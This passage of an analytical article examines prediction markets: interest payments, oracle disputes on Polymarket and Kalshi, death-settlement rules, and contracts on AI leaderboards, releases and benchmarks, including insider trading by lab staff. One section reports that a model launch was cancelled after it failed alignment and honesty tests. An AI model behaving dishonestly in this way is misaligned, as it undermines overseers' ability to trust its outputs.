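Exchanges can offset the cost of waiting by paying interest. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, which may explain why the bias survived there. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions in October 2024. It now pays 3.50% to users in the United States who keep an average monthly balance of at least $250. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price and can change the rate at any time, so a trader can't lock in a return for five years.

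The spring 2026 version of Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* sets the rate at 4.00%, but only in eligible markets. Polymarket listed 13 eligible events that season, all about politics or geopolitics, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. The company paid the money from its own treasury and reserved the right to limit the total.

Interest helps most on the more expensive side of a contract, where more money is locked up. At Kalshi's 3.5% rate, a No contract worth 85 cents earns about three cents a year, while a Yes contract worth 15 cents earns half a cent. If the price holds steady and the trader invests the interest elsewhere at 4%, the five-year price range for a 10% event narrows from 8.2–26.0 cents to 9.7–12.4 cents. An impossible event can then trade at no more than 2.6 cents.

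The improvement is much smaller for a trader who expects 10% a year from shares, whose range only narrows from 6.2–44.1 cents to 7.2–35.6 cents. The interest also falls if the price moves against the trader, so someone who buys at 50 cents and sees the price drop to 25 cents then earns interest on 25 cents.

More money in a market doesn't always mean more information. On Polymarket, anyone can turn $100 into 100 Yes and 100 No contracts. In eligible markets, Polymarket pays a reward of 4% a year on both, so that person earns it without taking any view of the event.

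It is too early to judge from real markets how well paying interest works. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, Kalshi had been paying it for 16 months, so no contract lasting longer than that had run its full term under the policy.

Maresca therefore tested this in a simulation, with the language model GPT-5.2 playing ten traders in each market. Each trader started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 draws that gave a good idea of the event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and then put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%. The market settled after either four days or two years, and contracts earned either 4% interest or none. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

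| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the two-year wait added 0.72 points to the average error. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. It had a much larger effect on participation, since traders facing a two-year wait put more than three times as much of their wealth into contracts when they earned interest. Interest didn't clearly narrow the final gap between bids and offers.

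The extra error is far smaller than the wait allows. Under the formula, a contract on a 5% event with two years to run can trade at up to 12.2 cents, and Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted a price of about 11. But all ten simulated traders were well informed and had no preference for long shots, so nothing pushed the price to the top of the range. On a real exchange, people who like cheap contracts would push it up, and the sceptics' willingness to wait would matter more.

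Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, and contrasts the 0.72 points with biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points attributed to Page and Clemen. That comparison is shaky because both figures are for 20-cent contracts, not events with a 5% or 95% chance, and the second is not a bias. Page and Clemen's 4.7-point gap covers all horizons, while 10.9% is how often political contracts paid out, so the gap there is 9.1 points.

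Simulated traders are useful for testing the mechanism in isolation, because the researcher can hold information fixed and knows the true probability. But they are a poor guide to how large the effect is among people. The instructions told the model to maximise its final wealth and described the other investments, while many real bettors never compare a bet with its alternatives. Maresca also dropped cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely bought contracts. Trading ended before the two-year wait began, so nobody could sell during it.

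### Loans and chains of short contracts

An exchange can also lend traders part of their stake. Manifold, the play-money site, has sometimes lent users back some of the mana they had bet. If a trader could borrow 80% of a contract's price interest-free and invest it at 4%, the top of the five-year range for a 10% event would fall from 26.0 to 13.7 cents.

With real money, the lender has to charge for both the use of the money and the risk. A loan at 4% doesn't help someone who could earn 4% elsewhere. The risk is large because a No contract can fall from 85 cents to nothing the moment the event happens, before the lender can sell it. Borrowing would also bring back the rush to sell before a trading halt, which event contracts mostly avoid.

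An exchange can also free up traders' money without lending them any. PredictIt did this in 2015, when it began requiring traders to put up only the most they could lose overall. But this works only for someone who holds several contracts that can't all lose, so it doesn't help with a single question about the distant future.

A five-year contract could instead be replaced with a chain of one-year contracts, each on whether the event happens that year if it hasn't happened already. A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 2.1% a year. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, each one-year contract can trade at up to 5.9 cents. Combining five such prices implies a five-year chance of 26.0%, the same as the top of the range for the single contract.

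The chain releases the locked-up money each year, though it doesn't reduce the possible error. Sceptics who were right can then bet their winnings again, and optimists who overpaid have less to bet next time. The yearly results also show readers whether the prices have been too high.

### Selling before the end

Traders can sell their contracts before settlement. Suppose Yes on the 10% event trades at 26 cents with five years to run, and a trader buys No at 74 cents. If Yes falls to 12 cents within a year, the trader can sell No at 88 cents and make 19%. The prospect of such returns should lead traders to buy No, which would push Yes below 26 cents.

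The first trader would have trouble finding a buyer at 88 cents, because that buyer would wait four years for an average payout of 90 cents, a return of about 0.6% a year. A buyer who wants 4% a year and plans to hold to the end will pay at most 76.9 cents. Selling at that price gives the first trader 4% before the spread and any fees on the sale, no more than the money would have earned elsewhere.

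Early selling therefore helps only if later buyers accept a lower return or expect to sell to someone else. They might if the exchange starts paying interest, or if the market attracts people who care more about the question than the return. Elections reliably attract such people, as Polymarket's 2024 presidential market did by October.

A trader who is sure that enough buyers will arrive two years before settlement and get the price right has to wait three years instead of five, which lowers the top of the range from 26.0 to 20.0 cents. An obscure question may never attract enough buyers, and its price can stay too high until the last few months, when the wait is short enough to make correcting it profitable.

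## Disputed and delayed resolution

After the event, traders wait for a ruling on what happened. The delay rarely costs them much. At 4% a year, five extra days cost about 5 cents on every $100. The larger risk is that the ruling goes the wrong way, and traders price that risk in long before the event.

### How the two exchanges decide

According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi traders who disagree with the exchange's staff and its Outcome Review Committee have no arbitration, independent appeal or ombudsman. If Kalshi finds that it can't determine an outcome, Rule 6.3(c) lets it settle the market at the last traded price. This power drew national attention around the Super Bowl.

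Polymarket leaves most decisions to UMA, a separate blockchain service with its own token. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, a procedure that accepts any proposed answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket's current documentation gives these steps:

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone proposes an answer | Once the outcome is known | A bond, typically $750 |
| Anyone may dispute it | 2 hours | A matching bond |
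| After a dispute, a new proposal and a new chance to dispute | A second round | The same bonds again |
| After another dispute, public debate | 24 to 48 hours | None |
| UMA token holders vote | About 48 hours | Voters stake tokens and can lose some |

An undisputed market resolves about two hours after someone proposes an outcome. A market that goes to a vote takes four to six days, and trading continues until it resolves.

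### What a $750 bond protects

A proposer who is right gets the bond back plus a small reward, $2 in the example in Polymarket Guide's *Proposal*. Risking the $750 bond to earn $2 makes sense only for someone more than 99.7% sure, which discourages guessing.

The bond does less to deter a trader who holds a position. Suppose someone holds 10,000 Yes contracts on an event that didn't happen, and proposes Yes anyway. If nobody objects within two hours, the contracts pay $10,000. If somebody does, the proposer loses $750. The false proposal is profitable on average if the chance that nobody objects is above 7%. With 50,000 contracts, that threshold falls to 1.5%.

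Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which explains how a baseball market on the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly, notes that the fast procedure assumes someone is available to dispute a bad proposal. Big markets have plenty of No holders watching, so the risk of a wrong resolution is greatest in a quiet market with one large position.

A successful disputer gets only half of the proposer's bond, or $375, so someone with no position in the market should dispute only if at least two-thirds sure of winning. The other half goes to UMA. According to 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution*, UMA takes this share because a cheating proposer who saw a dispute coming could otherwise dispute first from another account and recover the whole bond.

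After a first objection, the oracle discards the disputed proposal and reposts the question. A second objection triggers a vote, so a trader who wants to stall for days has to object twice and risk $1,500.

### After the event, the price forecasts the ruling

Let e be the chance that the event happens, y the chance of a Yes ruling if it does, and n the chance of a Yes ruling if it doesn't. Ignoring the wait, the contract is worth

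price = e × y + (1 − e) × n

If a market has a 95% chance of resolving Yes when the event happens and a 2% chance when it doesn't, an event with a 30% chance should trade at 29.9 cents, so the risk of a bad ruling barely changes the price. An event with a 2% chance should trade at 3.9 cents, and about half of that comes from the chance of a mistaken Yes. Once everyone knows the event has happened, the price should be 95 cents, with the 5-cent discount reflecting the chance of a mistaken No.

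A reader who has some idea of y and n can estimate the event's probability from the price, using e = (price − n)/(y − n). Calibration studies instead compare prices with official results, so they would count 3.9 cents as the right price for that 2% event.

Disputes mostly arise when something has half happened. Here is an invented contract on a peace deal:

| What happens | Chance | Chance of a Yes ruling | Share of the price |
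|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that clearly counts | 20% | 98% | 19.6 cents |
| An interim deal that might count | 30% | 40% | 12.0 cents |
| No deal | 50% | 1% | 0.5 cents |

The contract trades at about 32 cents, although the chance of a deal that clearly counts is only 20%. If the interim deal happens, the price goes to 40 cents. After that, news about the war moves the price only if it might sway the voters, while a hint about how a large token holder will vote can move it a long way.

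Polymarket traders faced this choice in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports more than $345 million in trading on whether and when the two countries would sign a peace deal. The contracts required a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina (2026) explains in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

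The contract with a 15 June deadline had drawn over $120 million, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. Its rules also accepted an agreement that otherwise clearly signalled a "lasting end to hostilities". Two days after the deadline, voting was still open and more than 99% of voting power had backed Yes.

A price snapshot in Struct's *Will the US-Iran deal be physically signed by June 30* (2026) shows Yes on that contract at 100%. Someone had just paid 64 cents for Yes on the narrower question of whether the two sides would physically sign the deal by the end of the month. The 100% price reflected how the vote was going, not whether the peace would last.

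Trading can be heavy after an event ends, even without a famous dispute. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), which quotes Wired, describes such trades. Someone who buys the winner at 99 cents earns about 1% but loses everything if the ruling goes the wrong way, so the purchase makes sense if the chance of a wrong ruling is under 1%.

### Two votes about Ukraine

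In March 2025 Polymarket traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal. The market resolved to Yes, although the two countries had reached no agreement. Someone challenged the result, and a large holder of UMA tokens cast enough Yes votes to sway the outcome, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

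*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that the voter's wallet had become one of the five largest stakers of the UMA token. Someone able to buy votes on that scale can easily rig the ruling.

The other vote concerned a Polymarket market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, who usually dresses casually, would wear a suit before July 2025. *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that the BBC, the *New York Post* and others described the outfit he wore on 25 June as a suit. The market still settled as No. It had attracted $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

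The No ruling is easier to defend than the minerals ruling. A reporter can call something a suit without meaning to decide a bet, and people honestly disagree about what a suit is. Earlier UMA disputes were also about the meaning of a word, such as whether rescuers had "found" the OceanGate submarine and whether Barron Trump was "involved" in a cryptocurrency. In contracts like these, much of the price reflected traders' forecasts, from the start, of how voters would interpret a word.

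### One death and four contracts

Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, was reported dead on 28 February 2026. Several exchanges had contracts on whether he would leave office, and Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* compares what they did.

| Exchange | The contract | What his death did |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Out of office by a stated date | Settled at the last traded price before his death |
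| Polymarket | Out as Supreme Leader by 28 February | Counted as out, but traders disputed whether reporting in time amounted to a consensus |
| Gemini, another US exchange | Remains Supreme Leader through 31 March, or a later date | Paid No |
| PredictIt | Leaves office by 1 May | Paid Yes |

Kalshi's rules had contained the exception for death from the outset, so that nobody could profit from a killing. The exception also changes what the price means. Let a be the chance that the leader leaves office alive by the deadline and d the chance that the leader dies first. If nobody sees the death coming, a holder gets $1 with chance a and roughly today's price back with chance d. So

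price = a + d × price, which gives price = a / (1 − d)

If a is 10% and d is 15%, the Kalshi price is 11.8 cents, while a contract that counts death as leaving is worth 25 cents. Prices on the two exchanges could therefore differ by about 13 cents even if their traders agreed on both probabilities.

The calculation fails once people see the death coming. Kalshi's contract reached about $21.7 million in volume, and trading continued for a while after the first reports, when many buyers thought they were about to collect $1. It then mattered a great deal which trade counted as the last. Breen describes the settlement price as the last price before the death, whereas DL News' *Inside Kalshi's 'death carveout'* describes it as the last price before official confirmation.

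Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses. If the settlement price was 20 cents, a trader who had bought at 70 cents during the confusion would have got 50 cents back, while one who had bought at 10 cents weeks earlier would have made 10 cents instead of the expected 90. Domer, a well-known trader, argued that Kalshi should have paused the market sooner and cancelled every trade made between the attack and the pause.

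On 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment that put the practice into its general rulebook. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* describes the new Rule 6.3(e), in force from 17 March. Kalshi can now go back to the last price before traders knew of, or reasonably expected, the circumstances that led to the death. If no traded price is fair, the Outcome Review Committee sets one. Kalshi can also halt trading when it reasonably believes that a death is imminent.

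### The same question in different words

The Khamenei contracts are an extreme case of a common problem. Exchanges have no shared way of identifying an event, so each writes its own question, names its own source and sets its own deadline. The newsletter writer Molly White found that platforms asking the same question about a public figure treated death differently, and that Kalshi's own contracts varied. One set of Kalshi's terms doesn't count death as leaving office. Another allows the exchange to settle every contract on the person at a "last fair price" it chooses.

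In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (January 2026) matched questions across ten exchanges, covering more than 100,000 events from 2018 to 2025. They compared wording, resolution rules and deadlines, and people checked the matches. About 6% of events appeared on more than one exchange at the same time. Contracts they judged equivalent differed in price by 2–4% on average after trading costs, even in busy markets.

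Contracts that appear to match can settle on different data. Kalshi and Polymarket both list a contract on the day's highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses a thermometer in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two readings often differ.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the price gaps mainly to friction. A trader who buys Yes on one exchange and No on the other can't net the two positions and has to fund both until the contracts settle. That explanation is plausible, but their test for riskless profit assumes that every contract resolves according to its stated rules. Suppose Yes costs 48 cents on one exchange and No costs 49 cents on the other. The pair costs 97 cents and seems certain to pay $1. If there is a 3% chance that the exchanges rule in opposite ways and both contracts lose, the pair is worth 97 cents and there is no profit to take. A gap of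 2–4% could therefore be partly fair compensation for the risk of conflicting rulings. Separating the two explanations would require data on how often matched contracts settled differently.

### Judges with bets

*SoK*, a survey of more than 35 blockchain-based designs by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, traces today's ways of deciding outcomes to two proposals from 2014. In Truthcoin, token holders vote on every outcome and lose money for bad votes. In the other, by a group associated with Princeton, traders rely on named arbiters. Kalshi's approach resembles the Princeton design, while Polymarket holds a vote only when people disagree. The survey lists as an open question whether such design choices have any measurable link with accuracy.

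A small number of voters decide UMA disputes, and many of them trade on Polymarket. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis from May 2026, summarized in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half the votes. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result.

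Barron's (2026) found more conflicts of interest in a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them (72%), people with live bets voted, and every one of those votes matched the voter's bet. The gap between 20% and 72% probably reflects differences in the periods studied and in how wallets were linked.

The perfect match between voters' bets and their votes is weaker evidence of self-interested voting than it seems, because someone who honestly believes the answer is Yes will both buy Yes and vote Yes. A better test would compare voters with and without bets in the same dispute.

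Polymarket replied that voters stake tokens and lose some of them for incorrect votes. But no outside record determines which votes are incorrect, so in practice the penalty falls on those who differ from the majority. A voter who cares only about the penalty should therefore vote the way they expect the majority to. A 99% result may mean that the answer was obvious, or only that voters could guess which side would win. A voter who holds 50,000 Yes contracts and whose vote raises the chance of a Yes ruling by ten percentage points gains $5,000 on average, which may far exceed the penalty.

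Traders also lobby before a vote by arguing their case in UMA's public chat channels. Some bettors told DL News that groups coordinate to sway these debates. The two people they named denied it and accused others of doing the same.

The number of disputes is rising. The newsletter Briefs, drawing on Bloomberg's analysis, reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by the time of its report, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket has also grown, so a typical contract may be no more likely to end in a dispute.

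### What exchanges can change

The simplest way to catch wrong proposals is to allow more time. If every market waited five days instead of two hours, the holder of a winning contract would lose about 0.055% of its value in interest, at 4% a year. The longer wait would be worthwhile for that holder if it prevented one wrong ruling per 1,800 markets. A trader who could earn 10% elsewhere would need it to prevent one per 730. Regular bettors would object more strongly, because they want to bet their winnings on the next game.

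An exchange can avoid much of that cost by lengthening the window and raising the bond only in markets with large positions. Polymarket's newer system seems able to do this. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes an oracle with added administrative controls, including a pause before anyone can propose an answer and a record of changes to the bond and the challenge period. This flexibility requires traders to trust whoever holds the controls.

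Naming sources in advance prevents many disputes. The sports terms in Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME* rank the sport's governing body first, then the league's site or data feed, then broadcasters and news agencies, and revisions made after the contract expires don't count. Naming sources doesn't settle what counts as "permanent" or a "suit", because no official body publishes the answer. An exchange can instead ask whether a document was signed, but most people looking up the Iran market wanted to know whether the war was over.

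Exchanges also change or explain rules after trading has begun. Polymarket can publish "additional context" but cannot use it to change a question's fundamental intent. Kalshi went further in October 2025, a week before the November elections, when it amended how it would determine election contracts it had already listed (*CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts*, 2025). A late clarification can prevent a bad ruling, but it also moves money between traders who read the old wording carefully and those who didn't.

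If the outcome stays unclear, paying the last traded price is roughly fair, since holders could have sold at that price. But it gives them a reason to push the price. For someone with 10,000 Yes contracts, raising the last trade from 20 to 30 cents is worth $1,000, and in a thin market it might cost very little. An average over a longer period, like the one Polymarket adopted for bitcoin, would make this harder. Under Kalshi's golf terms, the exchange chooses the "last fair price" if a player withdraws before the first round. This lets it ignore a suspicious trade, but traders can't be sure what they will get.

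Refunding what each trader paid makes identical contracts worth different amounts to different holders. If Yes trades at 60 cents and a refund looks likely, someone who bought at 10 cents does better to sell, while someone who bought at 90 does better to hold. The price then depends on what traders paid as well as on the event. Reimbursing only net losses, as Kalshi did, lets winners keep their gains, but traders who come to expect it can buy during a dispute, expecting the exchange to cover any loss. It also makes the exchange pay for unclear questions, which gives it a reason to write clearer ones.

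Kalshi normally closes a market before ruling on it, while Polymarket keeps trading open during a dispute. Open trading lets people who need their money sell their positions, and it gives outsiders a running estimate of the ruling. It also lets voters add to their bets once they can guess how the vote will go. An exchange could keep trading open but bar voters from trading in the markets they vote on, but only if it could tell which wallets belong to the same person.

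## Markets on AI models and their capabilities

Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts on which company will have the best AI model, when the next model will come out and how high a model will score on a test. Employees of a few companies often know the answers early, and some can change them.

Most of the money arrives shortly before the deadline. By late April 2026, traders had put $395,600 into a contract on OpenAI having the best model at the end of that month, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*. Five months before their deadline, the year-end contracts had drawn $194 for OpenAI and $1,400 for Google, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. A placeholder listed there as "Company B" stood at 50 cents although nobody had traded it. Weekly markets are small too. One outcome in an April market on the top model drew $1,182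 from 35 traders, according to Polymarket's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*.

### Leaderboard contracts

The "best model" contracts on both exchanges settle on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* and *TOPAI*, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* use the leaderboard in several ways.

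| Contract | When the leaderboard counts | Two models tied for first | Leaderboard goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named model is first (Kalshi) | 10 a.m. Eastern on one date | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release | Kalshi sets the payout under its rulebook |
| Company is first on any day (Kalshi) | 10 a.m. every day until the deadline | Nobody counts as first | Kalshi may review the outcome |
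| Best company at the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | One check at the end of the year | Alphabetical order, as a last resort | The market waits, then uses another source |
| Any model reaches a stated score in 2026 | Any time until 31 December | Doesn't matter | The market waits, then resolves No |

Ties are common because Kalshi uses a ranking that treats two models as level when their margins of error overlap. If one model scores 1,500 and another 1,495, each give or take 8 points, both rank first. Kalshi's contract on a named model pays for the one with 1,500, while its contract on a company being first pays for neither that day. Arena also offers a setting called style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. The market in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* settled with style control on, and the score market in the table settles with it off,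 so the setting can change who wins.

Developers can influence the score through what they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period it covers. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered variants on the real site and got higher scores by choosing the best one, even when the models were identical or nearly so.

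The distortion is larger when the variants are equally good and the company picks the one that scored highest by luck than when one variant really is better.

Averaging over time, which worked for bitcoin contracts, does little to remove this kind of luck. Suppose a company privately tests ten copies of one model, each on 1,200 votes, which leaves a typical error of about 10 points in each score. The luckiest copy will score about 15 points too high. The company publishes that copy, another 1,200 votes arrive evenly over the next month, and Arena pools them with the old ones. By the end of the month, the excess has fallen to about 8 points. A contract that settles on that day's score would include those 8 points, while one that settles on the month's average would include about 11, because the average includes the early days, when the excess was largest. Counting only votes cast after public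 release would remove the excess.

Averaging helps more with a launch timed for the deadline. If a new model takes first place on 30 December, its two days in the lead would barely affect an average over the month. But that average would give the wrong answer to a reader who wants to know who is ahead at the end of the year. Averaging over the final week is a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested it on leaderboard contracts, and the bitcoin evidence offers only weak support because it concerns pushes lasting seconds.

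Developers have little reason to distort the leaderboard to win a bet, since the publicity from first place is worth far more to them than these markets could pay. They will choose their submissions carefully whether or not anyone is betting. The price may then be an accurate forecast of an inflated score, and a Brier score can't detect the inflation because it compares the price with the official result.

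Contracts that pay if a company is first at any time are the most exposed to luck, since a single day in first place is enough. A snapshot of Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* shows $14,200 of trading across 14 companies. The nine cheapest contracts, which include Amazon, Baidu, Mistral and the delivery company Meituan, cost 7 to 11 cents each and 82 cents in total. If those prices were probabilities, the expected number of these companies to reach first place by the end of the year would be 0.82. That looks too high, and it fits the general overpricing of long shots. The year's wait for payment can't explain it, since interest at 4% a year adds at most about 4 cents to each price. Buying No on all nine would earn about 10% if none reached first place, but only $3,761 had been traded in those contracts, and nobody had traded Alibaba's.

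The best-supported change to these contracts is for the exchange to specify the setting, the tie-break and a substitute source in the wording in advance. Instead of fixed position limits, Kalshi's two contracts both set an accountability level, above which a trader must answer to the exchange, but they measure it differently. The named-model contract sets the level at $25,000, which buys 500,000 contracts at 5 cents. The company contract sets it at 25,000 contracts, which cost $1,250 at that price and can never pay more than $25,000. A level set in contracts works like a cap on winnings, so it is the better form where staff at a developer, or at Arena, know which unreleased models are doing well, though no experiment has tested this.

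### Release dates

Release-date contracts with different deadlines together forecast how likely a release is in each period. In mid-August 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) showed $161,418 of trading on OpenAI's next large model. The price was 1 cent for release by 15 August, 13 cents by the end of August, 40 by 15 September, 78 by the end of September and 89 by the end of October. Traders therefore saw the second half of September as the most likely time, at 38%. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, in the first half of the month, which traders had given a 27% chance.

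Kalshi ran two sets of release-date contracts on the same OpenAI model. One paid if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" before a given date, and the other paid if it released Astra, under any name, before that date. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) used the two sets to estimate how likely traders thought it was that OpenAI would use the GPT-6 name. On the afternoon of 2 September, the GPT-6 contract for release before October cost about 88 cents and the Astra contract cost 98.5 cents. Since any GPT-6 released by then would almost certainly be Astra, dividing the GPT-6 price by the Astra price gives an 89% chance that OpenAI would use the name.

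That price had swung wildly in the preceding day, while the Astra contract stayed above 90 cents for most of it.

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 released before 1 October |
|---|---|
| 1 September, evening | up to 49 cents |
| 2 September, 4 a.m. | 61 cents |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | 19 cents |
| 2 September, 12:30 p.m. | about 84 cents |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | 87 to 89 cents |

Hari found no OpenAI statement explaining the midday jump. The next day OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

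The trading records only loosely fit the suspicion that someone with advance knowledge of the name was buying. The number of open contracts fell from about 86,000 to 80,000 during the jump, so much of the buying came from people closing bets against the name. A rumour that reached many traders at once would produce the same pattern, and insider buying at noon doesn't explain why the price had fallen to 19 cents an hour and a half earlier.

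Hari also gave six language models the contract rules and the public record, without any prices, and asked how likely the GPT-6 name was. Their median answer was 39%. The afternoon market gave the actual result 2.3 times the probability that the models did, which is modest evidence that its traders had information missing from the public record. The 11 a.m. market, at about 20%, was less accurate than the models.

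The episode is evidence against halting these markets when the price moves sharply. If an official had stopped trading at 11 a.m. to investigate the slide, the displayed price would have stayed at 19 cents the day before a launch that made the contract pay out.

Polymarket's rules require that a model be available to the general public, so how OpenAI staged the launch could matter as much as its date. On 3 September, OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised other customers access over the coming days. Polymarket's contract on release by 3 September had cost 85.5 cents the day before, so buyers at that price were betting on how OpenAI would stage the rollout as well as on the launch.

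### Trading by company staff

There is good evidence that some technology employees trade on inside information. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message reported by *Wired* and summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company has not named the person or described the trades.

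In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports. The traders could also have guessed well, because people outside the labs watch for signs of a coming launch. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023. The company uses account age, trading history and bet size, which can pick out a keen newcomer as easily as an insider.

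The best-documented case is the Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million from the company's search data, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). *Google employee charged with $1M Polymarket insider trading bet on search term* quotes Google as saying that the engineer found the material with a tool open to all its employees. If so, any employee could have been an insider, and monitoring a small launch team would not have been enough.

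OpenAI's policy bars employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". To enforce it, the company has to show what an employee knew when placing a bet. A ban on all trading in contracts about one's own employer would be easier to check. It would also cover employees who use influence instead of information, such as an evaluator who has bet against a release by 15 September and asks for another week of tests. Most staff probably have more money at stake in a successful launch, through their shares, than they could make in any of these markets. But several people may be able to delay a launch by a few days, and it may be easy to do.

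The exchanges have mixed reasons to help stop insider trading. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders because their trades add information to the price.

### The release that OpenAI called off

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI staff must have known the test results before then, so in a well-functioning market the price of an October launch might have fallen before the announcement.

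Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) covered this release almost exactly. It opened on 4 September and paid if an Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher reached the general public by the deadline. Soon after, the contract for 31 October was priced at 29 cents and had never traded. The one for 31 December was priced at 74 cents, with $1 traded. Polymarket still told visitors that "the market collectively assigns a 74% chance" to a release by then.

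Somebody who had seen the failed tests could have bought No on October at around 71 cents and made 41% within two months. But nobody else was trading, so there was almost no money to win. An employee therefore had little temptation to trade, and outsiders had no useful price. Rules on trading halts or position limits would have made no difference to this market.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Because the contract covers "6.1 or higher", October should lose and December should win, even though OpenAI had shelved the model that traders were presumably expecting. A contract naming only GPT-6.1 would have been a poor guide to when the next Astra would arrive. The broader wording is a better guide to that, but the contract's price does not measure the chance that a particular model will pass its tests.

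For release dates, the evidence supports capping how many contracts each person can hold, because staff who know the date can buy at low prices. It also supports quoting the price from a fixed time, such as two weeks before each deadline, since the price in the last days may reflect a few employees' knowledge. Closing trading early is harder to justify, because only the company knows when the launch will be. The cases above show that staff trade, but not how much their trading affects the accuracy of the price.

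### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, and a contract on a benchmark score can stay open after models have nearly reached the maximum. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, came out in March 2026. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A contract on a model reaching 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2027 would have been worth about $1 with almost 16 months left, and its price would have given no information about later progress.

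Organisations that run such tests respond by changing them. On 20 November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The report found that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

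At that pace a model would reach 100 hours in about 6.8 months, in the middle of June 2027. The outcome of a contract with a 30 June deadline would then depend partly on how long METR takes to test a new model. A two-month delay would make the latest published figure about a third lower than the true one. The exchange could fix this by counting any model released before the deadline and waiting a stated time for its score. If METR changed its tasks again in the meantime, traders would also need to know whether a figure from the new tasks counts.

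The rule for a missing score can affect the price more than the delay does. The Arena score market in the table above, for example, resolves No if its source disappears permanently. Suppose the benchmark contract has the same rule, with a 60% chance that some model passes the threshold and an independent 30% chance that the organisation retires the test first. The contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents, and a reader who takes that price as the chance of a model passing would underestimate it by 18 percentage points.

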